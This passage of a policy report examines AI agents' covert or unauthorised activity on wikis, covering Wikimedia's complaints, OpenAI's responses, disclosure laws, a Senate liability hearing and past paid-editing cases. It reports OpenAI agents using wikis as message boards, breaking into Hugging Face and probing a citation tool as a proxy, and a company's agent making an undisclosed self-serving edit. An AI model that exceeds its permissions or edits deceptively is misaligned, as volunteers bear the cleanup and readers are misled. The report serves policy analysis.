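In its statement of 5 October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation asked AI companies to at a minimum make their systems easy for non-profit website owners to identify, so that the owners can "choose how they interact with our services", as Greig quotes it. It also said that OpenAI had to acknowledge its responsibility to monitor and prevent the risks its agents create, because the burden was "falling onto everyone else, including smaller organizations".

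Identification costs a company little once it knows which traffic is its own, but Petrillo and Müller report that big companies don't always know what they are taking from Wikimedia, since several teams may collect the same data. Monitoring costs more, but OpenAI's review of its past agent activity shows that checking only afterwards can be expensive too.

The experts Muncaster consulted backed the Foundation but assigned responsibility differently. Jamie Beckland of APIContext called the findings a serious failure of safety controls, then said that every organisation with a public service must now be able to recognise and block unsuitable agents. DseWiki's host, a retired developer, would therefore have to buy or build such a system. Bri Frost of Cloud Range placed responsibility on whoever deploys the agent, and advised testing it first with vague or badly written instructions to see whether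 it stays within its permissions.

OpenAI has accepted part of the criticism. In September it acknowledged that its agents had used wikis as message boards and that such incidents called for more transparency, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity* (2026) reports that it has also notified the affected organisations and added safeguards since its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI has not conceded any role in the Wikidata outage. Two days after the Foundation's statement, it told the Russian state news agency that its continuing investigation had not so far found that its activity affected Wikimedia's service in May (RIA Novosti's *OpenAI не нашла доказательств связи своих ИИ-агентов са сбоем в Wikimedia* (2026)). This is compatible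 with the Foundation's statement, which said only that the traffic "may have contributed".

On the day the statement appeared, Altman argued in an interview with Politico that the technology's benefits made it worth putting up with "some bad things happening", Greig reports. The Foundation's complaint is largely about who has to put up with them, since volunteers clean up after OpenAI's agents while OpenAI collects the revenue.

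AI companies can agree on common rules. On 30 October OpenAI announced that it would honour a shared signal in robots.txt, the file where site owners post requests to automated visitors (OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*). Google, Microsoft and Anthropic have said they will honour it too, according to TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan*. The signal is voluntary and covers only the use of a site's content for training, not whether bots may visit or agents may edit. But it spares site owners from writing separate rules for each company, and they could use a similar signal to say that agents may read a wiki but not save changes without approval.

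A supplier could enforce such a rule without judging whether any text is promotional. Saving an edit requires a particular kind of request, which the supplier's software can recognise and could refuse to send unless the customer had shown that the wiki approved its agent. The software could also add the customer's disclosure to the edit summary automatically. One change by a large supplier would cover all of its customers' agents on every participating wiki. An operator could still avoid these controls by having the agent write the text and saving it with the operator's own program, or by running a freely downloadable model on a private machine.

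### What usage policies forbid

AI companies' rules address deception in general terms. In early 2025, OpenAI's usage policies banned false online engagement, such as invented comments and reviews, and told developers to make sure automated systems disclosed that they were AI unless this was obvious. OpenAI replaced these rules that October with shorter ones against manipulating or deceiving people. Anthropic's September 2025 policy also banned deceptive content such as fake reviews and comments. None of these policies mentioned undisclosed paid editing of an encyclopedia.

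A supplier could reasonably treat a covert campaign with ten accounts as a breach. Norvane's single edit is a harder case because the company's instruction was to keep the article "accurate, current and well sourced", and both halves of the new sentence have a source. The deception lies in concealing who requested the edit. To detect it, the supplier would have to notice that the customer was the subject of the article and that the account disclosed nothing.

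Still, the AI company is in a much better position to do so than a patroller. It can see the system prompt, the sources the agent opened and everything the agent saved. It could also run the same task without the customer's instruction to see whether the fine stays in. Doing this routinely would mean reading customers' private instructions on behalf of a website, and many businesses that use agents lawfully would object. A narrower duty to keep logs and to check them when a wiki complains would intrude less.

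### What the law already requires

Several laws touch on hidden automation or hidden payment, but lawmakers wrote none of them with encyclopedias in mind.

| Rule | In effect | Who has the duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | From 2 August 2026 | Suppliers of AI systems | Let people know when they are dealing with AI, and mark generated text so that machines can recognise it |
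| EU AI Act, Article 50 | From 2 August 2026 | Organisations that use AI in their work | Disclose AI-written text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest |
| US Endorsement Guides | Last revised in 2023 | Advertisers and those who endorse them | Disclose payment and other important connections |
| US rule on reviews and testimonials | From 21 October 2024 | Businesses | Not write, buy or sell fake reviews |
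| California's bot disclosure law | From 1 July 2019 | Anyone who uses a bot to promote a sale or sway a vote | Not mislead people about its being a bot |

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to covering an agent's edits. Article 50 requires disclosure of AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, which could well include a sentence about a regulator's fine. The Act applies to companies outside the EU if people inside it use the system's output, and breaches of Article 50 can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. However, no disclosure is necessary if a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. An employee at Norvane who read the sentence before clicking "publish" might satisfy that exception, and the volunteers who later checked the edit would have no way to know whether anyone had reviewed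 it.

The duty to mark generated text has a practical weakness because a hidden label in a file disappears when somebody pastes the words into Wikipedia. A watermark in the choice of words survives pasting, but a detector needs a fair amount of text to find it, usually more than one sentence. Suppliers may also have had more time to comply, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market until February 2027. The act requires people to disclose that AI wrote something, but not that a client paid for it.

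In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive trade practices. Under its Endorsement Guides, an advertiser who pays for apparently independent praise must disclose the connection. That reasoning fits a covert edit fairly well, because readers assume that Wikipedia's text does not come from the company it describes. But the guides are only the agency's interpretation of the law, and the FTC would still have to show that the edit was likely to mislead consumers about something that mattered to their decisions. The 2024 rule on fake reviews allows fines for each violation and covers AI-written reviews, but it defines a review as a consumer's evaluation on a site that collects such evaluations, which excludes encyclopedia articles.

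California's law requires even more proof. Wikipedia easily meets its size threshold for a platform, which is 10 million monthly visitors from the United States. But the person using the bot must intend to mislead someone about its artificial identity, in order to deceive them about the content and so encourage a purchase or influence a vote. Norvane could argue that it was protecting its reputation and selling nothing. The law also defines a bot as an account whose activity is substantially automatic, so it might not apply if an employee approves each edit.

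In May 2012 the Higher Regional Court in Munich ruled on a company's suit against a competitor over edits to a German Wikipedia article on frankincense preparations. It held that a business that edits Wikipedia to influence customers is engaged in covert advertising, and that readers can't be expected to look for a disclosure on the talk page. This is stricter than Wikipedia's own rules, which accept a disclosure there. The court's reasoning depends on the commercial purpose of the edit, not on who or what made it, so it should apply equally to an agent. Competitors may be more effective enforcers than regulators because they have money at stake and can sue, though they have to find out about the edit first.

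### The Senate's debate on liability

On 30 September 2026 a United States Senate subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. Its chairman, the Republican Josh Hawley, argued that agents are products and that "it's the people who made it who should be responsible" when reckless design causes serious harm (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). The day before, he had announced a bill that would make AI firms liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. By 1 October he and the Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced legislation on civil and criminal liability for hacking by agents (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 2026).

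Dividing liability between designers and users makes sense for wikis too. OpenAI both designed and ran the agents on DseWiki, but when a company sends an agent to polish its own article, the model's developer is only partly to blame. However, the bill is about hacking. Norvane's agent used the edit button that Wikipedia offers to everyone, and writing a misleading sentence isn't hacking in any sensible sense of the word. The bill would better fit the attempts to turn a Wikimedia citation tool into a proxy.

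Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that state rules on negligence and defective products, along with the FTC's powers over deception, might already cover some of this conduct. He thought criminal law would be harder to apply, because many offences require proof of intent and lawmakers wrote them for human offenders. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that Ohm urged Congress to consider strict liability, under which a company pays for harm whether or not it was careless. He suggested it for physical injury, death and damage to critical infrastructure, which would not include damage to an encyclopedia article.

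Intent is less of an obstacle in a promotional case than in Ohm's examples. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted its agents to post on DseWiki, but somebody at Norvane did want a better article. The instruction in the system prompt would be good evidence of that if a court could obtain it. Another witness, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, recommended preserving agents' written reasoning so that people can reconstruct what the agents did. That would also help here.

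Other Republicans on the subcommittee were wary of new rules. Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed competition with China. President Trump had just hosted AI executives who signed a safety commitment that he called "morally binding", but Andy Kim, the senior Democrat, doubted that voluntary commitments would be enough. The White House would rather rely on lawsuits than on new regulation. However, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that experts doubt whether American law covers rogue agents at all. If they are right, these lawsuits may fail because there is no law to sue under.

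A wiki's losses may also be too small to justify a lawsuit. In an earlier example, a thousand doubtful paragraphs took up 167 hours of volunteers' time. At £25 an hour, that is about £4,200 of work, which is probably less than a lawsuit would cost, and a court might award nothing for unpaid work. Strict liability would not solve this, because the wiki would still have to show a loss even though it would no longer have to prove fault. Allowing the wiki to claim a fixed sum for each covert edit would help, as would a court order to stop the edits. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, sought a court order when it sued OpenAI in California on 29 September over the Hugging Face break-in. Liu reports that it wants the court to bar OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission and is not asking for money. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without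 merit".

If such a case involved a wiki, it would depend on what counts as permission. Wikipedia invites the public to edit but requires approval for automated accounts, so a court would have to decide whether breaking a rule written by volunteers makes access legally unauthorised.

### A letter to Wiki-PR

The Foundation has itself put legal pressure on a covert editing business. On 19 November 2013 its law firm, Cooley, emailed a cease-and-desist letter to Wiki-PR, less than a month after Wikipedia's editors banned the company. Wiki-PR's chief executive, Jordan French, told The Guardian that his company was working with the Foundation and its lawyers "to sort this out" and expected to have news within a week. The Foundation confirmed that it had been in contact with Wiki-PR but denied that it was negotiating. Wiki-PR would have to ask the community to let it edit again.

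The dispute apparently never reached court, and the founders' second firm, Status Labs, reportedly kept editing for clients. The more lasting result was the duty to disclose payment, which gave the Foundation a clear rule to cite in later cases.

Wiki-PR was about as easy to pursue as a covert operator can be, because it advertised and had a name, an office in Texas and two known founders. The Foundation could not have written to the person behind Orangemoody, because nobody has identified them. With a company that runs its own agent, such as Norvane, the lawyers can find nothing until an insider talks. Agencies that sell AI editing to the public are easier to pursue because they must list their Wikipedia accounts in their advertisements. If an agency lists none, the Foundation can write to it before anyone has traced its edits.
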